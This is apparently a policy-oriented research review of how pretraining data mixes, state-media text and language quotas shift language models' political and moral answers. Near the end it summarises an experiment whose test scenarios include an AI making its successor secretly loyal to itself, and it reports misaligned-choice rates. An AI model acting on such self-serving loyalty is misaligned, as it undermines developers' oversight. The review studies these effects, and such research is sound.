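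The developers tested Apertus's knowledge of cultures, not the values it expresses. On a set of questions about Switzerland, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 67.2 per cent, against 62.0 for K2-Chat, another fully open model. K2-Chat was slightly ahead on BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge about many cultures. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which covers the version released this October, also reports tests of knowledge. The 8-billion-parameter model of that version trails Qwen3.5-9B by 13 points on general knowledge in English but by only two or three on multilingual and cultural tests. Multilingual training text may well have narrowed the gap. But a model can correctly report that Swiss voters banned new minarets in 2009 without supporting the ban in its answers.

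Nobody appears to have measured whether a larger domestic or non-English share of the training text brings a model's answers closer to local survey answers. Rystrøm and colleagues related survey agreement to a model's skill in a language rather than to that language's share of the training text. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek with answers to the European Social Survey, but none of these companies publishes its data mix.

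Teuken is a German model designed to reflect European values better than English-centred models do. In the study by Buyl and colleagues, it stood out at the progressive end of the main axis when questioned in French or Spanish. But the team did not compare it with European opinion, and its scores are hard to interpret because it used the rating "very negative" unusually often.

Testing Apertus and a few similar models against national surveys would take little effort, but it would provide little evidence about quotas. To be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, the correlation between domestic share and survey agreement would have to exceed about 0.88 with five national models, or about 0.63 with ten. The models would also differ in size, age and post-training.

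### Russian models built on Chinese weights

Domestic models are not always trained on domestic data. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro with the weights of Qwen-2.5-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. T-Bank's T-Pro and T-Lite and the Cotype models from the telecoms company MTS are also built on successive generations of Qwen. Sber, the state-controlled bank, says it trains its GigaChat models from scratch, though with an architecture modelled on DeepSeek's. An architecture is only the design of the network and, unlike weights, contains nothing learned from text.

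YandexGPT 5 Pro was built from the weights of a Qwen model, so a study that counts it as Russian is comparing a mixture of Chinese and Russian training with the training of other models. (Buyl and colleagues tested an earlier model, YandexGPT 4 Lite.) Researchers could also use the shared weights to study what Yandex changed, by putting the same questions to YandexGPT 5 Pro and the original Qwen model. Any difference in values would come from what Yandex added or from how each company runs its model.

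Bespoke Labs, a Californian company, also trained a model with the help of DeepSeek-R1. China Media Project found that the model called Taiwan "an integral part of Chinese territory" in both English and Chinese. But DeepSeek trained its own smaller models on R1's outputs, and they almost never gave censored answers in English, so using a Chinese model to train another does not always transfer its political positions.

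A comparison between countries leaves far more uncontrolled than one between prompt languages, and neither isolates the data mix as a data ablation can:

| Comparison | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| By prompt language | Language, exact meaning after translation, the model's skill in the language, and sometimes its reasoning language | Weights, training data, post-training and developer |
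| By developer's country | Training data, post-training, law, model size and age, and often the host and its filters | The questions and, if the researchers choose, the prompt language |
| By data mix, in a data ablation | Shares of text by language, country or source, along with any differences in topic and quality | Architecture, amount of training, post-training and questions |

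## State media traced from training data to answers

Comparisons between languages and between countries start from a model's answers and infer their source in the training text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), a team of seven at American universities, started instead with news that the Chinese government had written or selected. They looked for it in a training corpus, tested whether commercial models had memorized it, and trained a model on it to see whether the answers changed. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in Nature in May, they argue from six linked studies that governments' control of their media already influences chatbots through the training data. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, they concede that none of the studies could prove this alone, so the argument depends on how well the findings fit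 together.

### State-coordinated news in a corpus

State-coordinated media is news text that a government scripts or curates, whoever publishes it. In China, the Publicity Department, the Communist Party's propaganda office, scripts articles that newspapers then print. Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses* describes the team's two collections, one of 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and one of 198,872 pieces from Xuexi Qiangguo, a widely used study app with ties to the Party.

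The first study compared these articles with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a multilingual corpus drawn mostly from Common Crawl, by looking for shared runs of five consecutive words. Two reports of the same event will share a few such runs by chance, but a large overlap usually means that one text copies the other or that both copy a third. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents, about 40 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia.

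The overall share of matches was 1.64 per cent, but most web pages have nothing to do with politics. Among documents that name Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. These higher figures are the relevant ones for political questions, because a model learns how people write about the National People's Congress mainly from pages that mention it.

Only about 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, says there that the same phrasing moves through "newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages". This helps explain why audits by web address find so little. Li and colleagues used web addresses and put state media at 0.2 per cent of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2. Twelve per cent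 of 1.64 per cent is also about 0.2 per cent. The corpora and the lists of outlets differ, so the agreement is partly luck, but it suggests a count of addresses could miss most of the state text in a corpus.

Matching makes errors, and Blueprint for Free Speech quotes the team's admission that their measure is "not perfect". It may count a dissident who copies out a state article to mock it, and it misses a blogger who puts the official line into new words. The matches therefore show how far the government's wording has spread, which is only a rough guide to the spread of its opinions. They also don't show whether the big AI companies train on this text, since a company could have filtered it out first.

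### Phrases that commercial models remember

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their corpora, so in the second study the team looked for traces of the text in the models. A model trained many times on a phrase can often finish it word for word. The team used a statistical method to choose 2,000 phrases, half of them most typical of state-coordinated media and half most typical of general Chinese web text. They gave each model the first half of each phrase and asked it to continue.

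According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, a program scores the model's ending by counting the single-character changes needed to turn it into the real one and dividing by the length. A score below 0.4 counts as memorised, so a 20-character ending can need up to seven changes and still qualify. This standard is lenient but applies equally to both kinds of phrase.

Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed 3 to 10 per cent of the state phrases. They did at least as well on these as on phrases from the general web. The models should have done worse on state-coordinated text if the companies had removed it, so the companies probably did not filter it thoroughly.

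The test can't measure how much state text each company used. Official Chinese prose is also highly formulaic, so a model might complete a slogan correctly without having seen that exact phrase often. Completing a Party slogan doesn't show that a model will endorse it, since the same model can explain in its next answer why critics reject it. Finding out whether state text changes a model's stance requires an experiment.

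### Training a model on state news

For the third study, the team chose Meta's Llama 2 13B because they needed a model that had seen little Chinese state media. They used continued pretraining, which means training a finished base model further on next-token prediction with added documents. They trained separate versions, each on one of three kinds of Chinese text: news scripted by the state, other news from state-controlled outlets, or general web pages from CulturaX. The team then post-trained the models in English to answer questions, and had GPT-4o judge which of two answers was more favourable to the Chinese government.

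After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the base model almost 80 per cent of the time when the questions were in Chinese. The figure would have been about 50 per cent if the articles had made no difference. For example, the team asked in Chinese if China was an autocracy. The base model's answer was yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles described the country as democratic, with a socialist system that reflects "people's democracy", a Party term.

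Scripted news had the strongest effect, followed by unscripted news from state-controlled outlets and then general Chinese web pages. This ranking suggests that the model did not change merely because it was trained on more Chinese or on more news from state-controlled outlets, and it supports the claim that the government's own wording matters. But scripted articles probably mention leaders and institutions more often than ordinary news does, so the ranking may arise simply because a model trained on 6,400 of them gets more political text.

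Waight and colleagues also found that the effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. In *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party*, Zuckerman singles out Japanese and Korean, and adds that a bias appeared in English too. Waight's team attributes the spread to tokens that these languages share with Chinese. This explanation is straightforward for Japanese, which uses many Chinese characters, but modern Korean rarely uses them. Llama 2 splits characters missing from its vocabulary into bytes, and Chinese and Korean characters have some bytes in common, so part of the spread may be specific to how this model splits text. A model with a larger vocabulary could behave differently.

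The size of the effect is a poor guide to what a corpus quota would do. Even at 1,000 tokens per article, 6,400 articles come to 6.4 million tokens, or about three millionths of the roughly 2 trillion on which Meta had trained Llama 2. So little text could hardly have had such an effect if the team had scattered it through the original pretraining. They added it at the end, and they caution in Good Authority that recently added documents influence a model more. Llama 2's training data also contained very little Chinese, so few other Chinese documents on the same subjects competed with the new ones. The team replicated the experiment with Llama 3.1, a newer Meta model.

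The third study does establish cause and effect, since adding the documents changed the answers. It leaves open whether the same would happen in commercial models, which are trained on much larger and more varied corpora and then go through much heavier post-training.

### Chinese answers against English answers

In the experiment, state news shifted Llama 2's answers more in Chinese than in English. This gave the team a prediction to test on commercial models. If the companies had trained on similar text, their models should also describe the Chinese government more favorably when questioned in Chinese than in English.

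In the fourth study, nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in the two languages, without being told which language each prompt had used. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China in 75.3 per cent of cases. On questions unrelated to China, the rate was no different from chance, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that GPT-3.5 is more positive about everything in Chinese.

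Language models then did the judging on a larger scale. Osmonbekov gives the share of comparisons in which the Chinese answer was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions:

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

The automated figure for GPT-3.5 is close to the human one, which gives some reason to trust the automated judge. The gap also tended to grow with model size.

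Researchers who write their own questions may pick the ones most likely to show an effect. The fifth study therefore took questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The pattern held for these questions too, and it extended to questions about Russia and North Korea. This fits the team's account, since Chinese state media generally cover both governments favorably.

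Several other explanations are also possible. Chinese writers who have never copied a state script may still praise the government, out of conviction or caution, and the model would learn from them too. A company may have done less post-training in Chinese. A model may also use the language to predict what the user wants to read and adapt its answer to that. The control questions do not rule out any of these explanations, because each could affect only answers about China. One could test the last explanation by asking in Chinese while stating that the user is a Taiwanese journalist. If the favourable tone disappeared, the model would be adapting its answers to who it predicts the user is.

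### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. It covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of a language's speakers. This condition excludes languages such as Spanish and Arabic, because no single government controls most of what people publish in them. Four models answered 6,051 prompts about the countries' governments and institutions, both in English and in the national language. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* that the study measured press freedom with the World Press Freedom Index.

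The less free a country's press, the more models' answers in its own language favoured the government compared with their answers in English. In countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, and in a few of these countries the national-language answers were slightly less so. The team describe this relation only as a correlation.

That restraint is justified because countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, including how much text in their language is on the web and how well models understand it. A model that knows little Turkmen may repeat bland official phrases because it has learned few others. The measure also depends on the English answers. English-language writing is probably more critical of authoritarian governments than of Norway's, so an answer in the national language can more easily be kinder than the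 English one. Some of the relation could therefore come from how the foreign press writes about each country. Comparing each country's language with several foreign ones, instead of English alone, would help to isolate this effect.

The relation could also come from either of two ways of controlling the media, and the experiment tested only the first. A government can add favourable text, as China does with its scripts. It can also stop journalists from publishing critical text, which raises the favourable share without anyone writing anything new. Suppose people in a country would freely write 60 critical articles about its president and 40 favourable ones. If censors block 50 of the critical articles, 80 per cent of the remaining articles are favourable. The blocked articles would not be in any corpus, and a search for state scripts would find none among the 50 that remain.

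### The replication on newer models

The Nature article spent almost a year and a half in review, and the companies had retired most of the models in it by the time it appeared, so the team reran the audits on current ones. Messing, who built the website for the results, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries. If the relation is linear, press freedom accounts for about 79 per cent of the variation between countries, which is high for a comparison of this kind. Every current model gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models tended to be more favourable in Chinese than the old ones.

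Ten newer models completed far more of the state phrases than the earlier five had. Larger models memorise more, but the method had also changed. The team told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. The scoring program now searched the whole output for the best match. The team rescored the old answers this way too, but they were shorter and so had fewer places for a match. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain. The comparison within each model is more reliable, and the newer models still completed the state phrases at least as well as the general ones.

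DeepSeek V4 Pro shows a weakness in comparing languages. It was strongly favourable to China in both, so the gap between its Chinese and English answers understates its lean. To compare models directly, Messing kept the language fixed, had a language model judge pairs of answers from nine current models, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts. This gives each chatbot $i$ a strength $b_i$ such that the chance of its answer being the more favourable of a pair is

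$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{b_i}}{e^{b_i} + e^{b_j}}.$$

Two equally strong chatbots each win half the time, and one with a lead of 1 wins about 73 per cent of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first in both English and Chinese. In a spot check, its English answers included stock Party phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy".

DeepSeek's answers could come from state text in its corpus, post-training under Chinese law, or both, and the ranking can't show which. Joshua Tucker, another of the researchers, argues in The New Times's *ИИ: кто обучает большие языковые модели* (2026) that DeepSeek drew attention to control during post-training and away from the training data. He sees the lean in Claude and ChatGPT as an unintended result of separate decisions. China chose to control its media, the organisation behind Common Crawl chose to archive Chinese news sites, and the AI companies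 chose to train on the archive. The team found no evidence that the companies wanted to please Beijing or that Beijing meant to influence chatbots.

### What a language quota would bring in

A quota for a language brings in whatever dominates the open web in that language, including the effects of media control. If a law made a developer add 100 million Chinese documents, and the developer drew them at random from a corpus like CulturaX, about 1.64 million would match state-coordinated media, 256 times as many as the 6,400 articles that changed Llama 2's answers. But they would be mixed with more than 98 million other documents and spread over the whole of pretraining. In the experiment, the version trained on general Chinese web text was the closest thing to a language quota, and it changed least. A random 6,400 documents from CulturaX would include only about 105 matches.

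A quota by country could bring in a higher proportion of state text than a quota by language. A rule requiring text from mainland China would exclude Chinese-language newspapers in Taiwan and the United States, which can criticise Beijing freely. State news is also easy to collect. Blueprint for Free Speech points out that state-owned outlets face less commercial pressure and rarely put their articles behind a paywall. Wang (2026) reports in *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos* that China now also plans to produce and export training data.

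Requiring developers to exclude every known government and news site would remove at most 12 per cent of the matching documents in CulturaX, or about 370,000, and leave 2.7 million. Ordinary deduplication does not solve the problem either, since the makers of CulturaX had already removed near-duplicate pages. Matching the text itself would catch far more, but it requires a large collection of state scripts like the one the researchers had for China. A regulator would need separate collections for Vietnamese and Turkmen. Text matching would also delete some writing by critics who quote the scripts.

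Even a perfect filter could not supply the articles that censors prevented people from writing, so a corpus of Turkmen pages without any state news would still contain little criticism of the Turkmen government. A developer could look for that criticism in the work of exiles and foreign broadcasters, but it would not count under a rule limited to domestic text.

The same evidence suggests that a language quota would do little to make a model more favourable to the government in countries with a free press, because models already describe such governments in much the same way in English and in the national language. The six studies did not cover taxes, religion or family life, so they don't show whether a quota would change what models say about those subjects.

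A rule on training data would not stop a chatbot that searches the web from drawing on state media, because it could still look up articles that the developer had removed from the corpus. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined which news outlets seven AI systems cite as sources. With English prompts, none of the systems showed a significant preference for state-controlled outlets. Such outlets received 16.7 per cent of citations when the prompts were in a country's own language, against 6.0 per cent in English. Russian prompts produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as English ones did. Some of that increase is natural, because a search in Russian returns Russian pages.

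## Experiments that change the sources and languages in pretraining

The state-news experiment changed Llama 2's answers by training the finished base model on additional documents. A quota would change the mix throughout pretraining, so a proper test of a quota has to do the same.

### What a clean test would need

If the Danish government wanted to know what a 30 per cent quota for Danish text would do, researchers could train models from scratch with Danish shares of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30 per cent, keeping the architecture, filters and total number of tokens the same. They would then give every model the same post-training and ask each one the same value questions.

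The experiments would need several models at each share of Danish, because two models trained on the same data differ slightly if they start from different random numbers. Suppose this chance variation has a standard deviation of 0.05 on a stance score from −1 to 1. With three models at each share, the difference between two shares has a standard error of $0.05 \times \sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.04$. In the earlier calculation with complete sharing between languages, going from 1 to 30 per cent Danish moved the answers by 0.12, which this test could just about detect. It would probably miss the 0.04 change from going from 20 to 30 per cent.

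The researchers also have to decide whether to replace English text with Danish or add Danish to the existing English. If they replace it, either the added Danish or the lost English could cause an effect. If they add to it, the models with more Danish also get more training. Running both versions is best, but Danish pages may cover different topics from the English ones, so a third version would also match the topics.

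These experiments are expensive because the cost of a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), training GPT-1914 on books from 1880 to 1914 took 90 hours on eight graphics processors, at an estimated cost of $1,440. The table applies the same price per calculation to larger models. Testing five shares with three models each would take fifteen runs.

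| Parameters | Training tokens | One run | Fifteen runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 774 million (GPT-1914) | 26.5 billion | $1,440 | $21,600 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about $240,000 | about $3.6 million |
| 7 billion | 5.9 trillion, as for Olmo 3 | about $2.9 million | about $43 million |

Newer processors would lower these figures, but collecting the data and post-training the models would add to them. A university could afford the training in the first row, but models of that size are barely coherent. Even Pythia-12B, with 15 times as many parameters, often showed no clear stance in the tests by Ceron and colleagues.

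Most researchers therefore use continued pretraining, which takes hours or days and starts from a model that can already write. But that model has already learned from somebody else's data mix. If that mix gave it a strong lean, the result may understate what the new text would do in a full pretraining run. The result may also overstate the effect, because the new text comes last in training.

### Partisan news and Reddit posts

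The first well-known test, reported in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023), used continued pretraining on two small models from 2019: RoBERTa, which fills in blanks, and GPT-2, which continues a text. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model on each of six corpora of similar size. Three corpora contained news articles, from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets respectively. The other three contained Reddit posts from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political forums, and each held roughly 33 to 47 million tokens. The team used a classifier to remove hateful posts because they wanted to test the effect of respectable partisan text.

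The researchers measured the models with the Political Compass, a popular online test of 62 statements that gives scores from −10 to 10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (liberal to conservative). RoBERTa filled the blank in "I ___ with this statement", and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to words like "agree" and "disagree". GPT-2 wrote a reply, and another model classified it.

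Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text to the right. The biggest move the team highlights came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis. Most other shifts were relatively small. The average changes for RoBERTa were:

| Training text | Social axis | Economic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| News articles | 0.64 | 0.90 |

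These averages may understate the individual shifts. The six-point move alone would average 2.0 over the three Reddit corpora, so either shifts in opposite directions cancelled out or the average includes other runs. The pattern still makes sense, because people on Reddit argue a lot about social issues, while newspapers report more on the economy.

Feng and colleagues then tried to create an extreme model by giving RoBERTa more partisan text and more passes through it. They expected this to make the model more partisan, but its economic score stayed close to the centre, and its social score changed somewhat without approaching either end of the scale. They took the small shifts as a sign that a model's original lean is hard to alter.

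They also divided the corpora at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. In most cases, the later text left the model further from the centre than the earlier text, which fits the view that American politics had become more polarised. In one contrary result, RoBERTa moved left on economics after training on later right-wing Reddit posts. The team suggests that it picked up anti-establishment feeling, but the scores were only moderately stable when they reworded the statements, so the shift could also be noise.

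The partisan text affected hate speech detection as well as answers to a political test. The team trained four of the RoBERTa models to detect hate speech, using the same examples for each. On posts attacking Black people, the model given right-wing Reddit posts scored 88.0, and the one given left-wing news scored 89.9. On posts attacking white people, the right-wing Reddit model scored 86.9 and the left-wing Reddit model 85.1. These gaps are small, but a content moderator would hardly expect them between models trained for the task on the same examples.

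Later work supports the direction of the effect more than its size. The state-news experiment found a strong shift, probably because Llama 2's training data included so little Chinese, whereas RoBERTa's already included a great deal of English text about American politics. If so, a quota should have the most effect on subjects and languages that the rest of the corpus hardly covers. The measured size also depends on the Political Compass test, which Feng and colleagues note has been criticized for vague statements, an unclear scoring method and a libertarian bias.

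### Changing the language share from scratch

Nobody appears to have trained models from scratch on different language shares and then measured the values in their answers. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of a language quota. The existing experiments measure skill or what happens inside the model.

*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) varied the share of English in the training text of models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters. When the amount of text in other languages was fixed, adding English until it made up 60 per cent of the total did not harm performance in those languages. When the total was fixed and English replaced other text, English could make up half of the total or more without lowering benchmark scores in the other languages. A government that hopes to improve a model's Danish by cutting its English may therefore gain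 less than it expects. The experiment does not show whether cutting English would make the model's Danish answers more Danish in outlook.

Another experiment tested whether a second language changes how a model represents ideas in English. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, trained 40 models with 310 million parameters, some on English alone and others on English plus Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. They looked at where 1,000 English concepts lay along 50 contrasts, such as individualism versus collectivism. For instance, "wedding dress" might lie nearer to "red" in a model also trained on Chinese and nearer to "white" in one trained only on English.

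Two separately trained models use different internal coordinates, so the team first rotated one model's representations to match the other's on 3,000 common English words. If $p_A(w)$ is the position of concept $w$ along a contrast in model $A$, the difference between models $A$ and $B$ over a set of concepts $C$ is

$$D = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{w \in C} |p_A(w) - p_B(w)|.$$

They subtracted the average difference between English-only models with different random starting points, so a result above zero means that the second language did more than chance. The median results over the eight languages were:

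| What the two models had in common | Same English documents | Different English documents |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Total amount of training | 0.53 | 0.32 |

The units have no everyday meaning, but the difference in the second row was about two to three times as large as in the first. The second row resembles a quota with a fixed training budget, because the bilingual model was trained on only half as much English as the other model. The English text that a quota displaces may therefore matter at least as much as the text it adds.

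Different second languages could move the same concept towards opposite ends of a contrast. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test whether the shifts matched the opinions of people who speak those languages. They trained only one model for each bilingual condition, on at most 100 million tokens, about 1/59,000 of Olmo 3's pretraining text. They also did not measure the models' answers, so it is unclear whether the shifts affect what a model writes. Still, the experiment makes it harder to assume that a quota for Danish text would leave a model's English unchanged.

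### Removing books, news or web pages

The best-known experiment on types of source is *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), in which Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. In one part of the study, they removed one kind of text at a time from the Pile. Question answering suffered most when they removed web pages or books, and they concluded that a variety of sources is broadly beneficial. Filtering out toxic text made models less likely to produce it but worse at other tasks. The choice of text therefore changed the models' behaviour, but the study did not test political or moral stances.

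Feng and colleagues compared 14 finished models and found that those related to BERT, an early Google model trained partly on a large collection of books, were generally more socially conservative than OpenAI's GPT models, which relied more on the web. They suggest this is because older books are less liberal than modern web pages. But they tested the BERT models by having them fill in blanks and the GPT models by asking for a reply, so the difference in method may account for some of the gap.

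Feng's comparison of news with Reddit is still the closest thing to a test of how source types affect a model's values. Nobody seems to have removed all the news, forums or encyclopedias from a large corpus, trained a model on the rest and measured its politics. The effect of removing encyclopedias would be hard to predict because Wikipedia is a tiny part of Olmo 3's pretraining text, but many other websites copy or paraphrase it.

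### Models that read only old text

A few teams have trained models only on text from before a certain year. Because this replaces the whole corpus, it should show the largest effect that a rule about sources could have.

Ranke-4B is a family of language models from the University of Zurich, trained on about 80 billion tokens of text, with cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946. Both pretraining and fine-tuning used only text from before the cut-off. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth write that these models reproduce the beliefs and moral judgements of their period more reliably than a modern model instructed to play a historical role, but the paper gives no measurements of the values.

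Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of text with a cut-off of 1913. Of these tokens, 97.7 per cent came from books in Harvard's library and 0.4 per cent from British parliamentary debates. To teach the model to chat, they built answers out of passages from old documents. A program rejected any answer containing a word that was neither in the passage nor on a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and a version of TypewriterLM wrote them for another 288,000. The team tested the model's general abilities and knowledge of historical events, but not its values.

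The largest of these models is talkie, with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They used examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias to teach it to converse. They then used Claude to judge its answers in preference optimisation, and finished by training it on conversations between Claude and talkie. They admit that this inevitably gave the model some modern habits, and that an earlier version spoke in numbered lists after the process.

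The team also had trouble keeping modern text out. They built a classifier to remove anachronistic documents, but talkie can still produce facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Old books may include a modern introduction, and some documents have the wrong date. A mandate to exclude text from a particular country would probably let some of it through in much the same way.

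Choosing old sources also means choosing whose opinions the model learns. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* found that the characters talkie invents are often physicians, journalists and gentlemen, with a surprising number in London. These are the kinds of people who published in English at the time. A national quota filled with digitised books would have a similar bias towards the country's educated classes. Poorly scanned books are also less useful as training text. In tests by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books were only 30 per cent as efficient as those trained on human transcriptions.

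### Moral judgements from before 1931

The clearest evidence about the values of such a model comes from a psychology experiment on how people see the past. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked talkie and GPT-5.5 to complete twelve sentences about moral questions, such as "The death penalty for a person who has committed murder is", with a verdict and a reason. They sampled 25 completions of each sentence and generally used the side the model took most often.

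The two models gave opposing answers on ten of the twelve subjects. In the team's published examples, talkie called spanking a child who misbehaves "justifiable" and marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful", because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". The other subjects included contraception, abortion, same-sex relations and paid work for married women.

The figure of ten out of twelve overstates how far apart the models are on moral questions in general, because the team looked for contested questions. They picked some from an American survey partly because public opinion on those subjects had changed a great deal. GPT-5.5 refused to take a side in 94 of 300 initial samples, so the team forced it to choose one. On euthanasia and spanking, talkie gave answers on both sides.

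It is also uncertain how well talkie represents the opinions of its time. Yakura and colleagues compared its verdicts with the oldest polls they could find on eight of the subjects, dating from 1936 to 1969, and the majority of respondents gave the same verdict on five. Coin tosses would match at least five of the eight majorities 36 per cent of the time. Opinion may have changed between 1930 and the polls, and the people who wrote books and newspapers were not a cross-section of the public.

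The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the old text. GPT-5.5 is far more capable than talkie and has had much more extensive post-training, and either difference could affect a moral verdict. The paper says in one place that talkie has no instruction tuning and in another that it is instruction-tuned. If it was tuned, its verdicts could reflect Claude's influence as well as the old text.

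A much better comparison is already possible. Levine's team also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on FineWeb, which talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* offers to researchers for controlled comparisons. The twin has the same architecture and was trained with the same amount of computing power, so the main difference is the corpus, including its topics and the quality of the scans. Researchers could give both base models the same twelve sentences before any post-training, at almost no cost. If the old model's completions still condemned interracial marriage and the twin's did not, pretraining text would be by far the most likely cause. That would show what replacing an entire corpus can do, though a 30 per cent quota would leave most of the modern text in place.

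## How much of a pretraining change survives post-training

Giving talkie and its modern twin the same moral questions would show what old text does to a base model. But the public uses chatbots, which have been through post-training too, so a data-mix mandate achieves its purpose only if its effect outlasts that stage. Retention is the part of an effect learned in pretraining that remains after post-training. To measure it, researchers need two models that differ only in their pretraining text. They give both the same post-training and test them before and after. If $T$ is the score of the model with the changed text and $C$ is the score of the control, then

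$$R = \frac{T_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{after}}}{T_{\text{before}} - C_{\text{before}}}.$$

Retention of 100 per cent means that post-training left the gap between the two models unchanged, and 0 per cent means that it closed the gap. A negative figure means that the gap reversed direction, which has happened in at least two experiments. The ratio is unreliable when the gap between the base models is small, because much of the denominator is then noise.

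### Documents about how AI systems behave

The most complete measurement concerns an unusual kind of value, how an AI itself should behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models behave badly partly because they have read so much about AI systems behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, varying only the text about AI. One model got about 1 per cent extra synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and textbook chapters, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and does the right thing. Another got a similar amount of text in which the AI does the wrong thing.

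The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it either follow the developers' goals or be secretly loyal to the model itself. The second choice is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the developers intend. Tice and colleagues asked every question in eight formats, with the two actions in both orders, because small models often pick whichever option comes first.

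All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, using data from Olmo 3. The team tested them with and without a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Here it told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions for which the team had also written training documents:

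| Change to the training text | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 30.9 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Good examples at the very end only | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| Bad examples throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
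| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| Bad examples at the very end only | 73.5 | 45.7 | 42.6 |

For the model with good examples throughout, the gap to the baseline was 35.5 points (44.7 − 9.2) before post-training and 24.2 points (33.5 − 9.3) afterwards with the system prompt, so 68 per cent of the gap survived. The figure was 61 per cent without the system prompt and 81 per cent with only "You are an AI assistant" as the prompt, which is closest to how the team had questioned the base models.

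The treated model's score barely changed, from 9.2 to 9.3. The gap narrowed because post-training improved the baseline, so these figures give no evidence that post-training erased what the documents had taught. The same 68 per cent retention could also come from a treated model that had lost a third of what it had learned, so a retention figure alone does not show why the gap narrowed.

The 68 per cent figure may not hold for other values, partly because the documents closely resembled the test. The base model's rate also fell from 40 to 6 per cent on the 1,503 questions for which the team had written no documents, so the model had not simply memorised answers. But those questions describe the same sort of dilemma. On a standard personality test, the base models barely differed on traits such as openness and agreeableness. Fiction, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the hero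 a loyal AI companion, worked much worse than the targeted documents. The team suggests this is because most of a novel's words go to plot and scenery. If so, a country that filled a quota with its national literature might change a model's values little per token.

Ordinary training can also produce low rates of misaligned choices without any special documents. With the same system prompt, the finished 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 made misaligned choices 7.7 and 13.3 per cent of the time. The comparison is loose because those models differ from Tice's baseline in both pretraining and post-training, but it suggests that the baseline had a lot of room to improve and that heavier post-training might have closed more of the gap. Tice's team used no reinforcement learning and had the resources for only one training run per condition.

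### Text added early and text added late

Adding the good examples only in midtraining, the last 9 per cent of base-model training, lowered the rate after post-training from 33.5 to 13.8 per cent with the system prompt. This was 81 per cent of the improvement from adding them throughout, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. The share was 73 per cent with the shorter prompt "You are an AI assistant" and 49 per cent with no system prompt.

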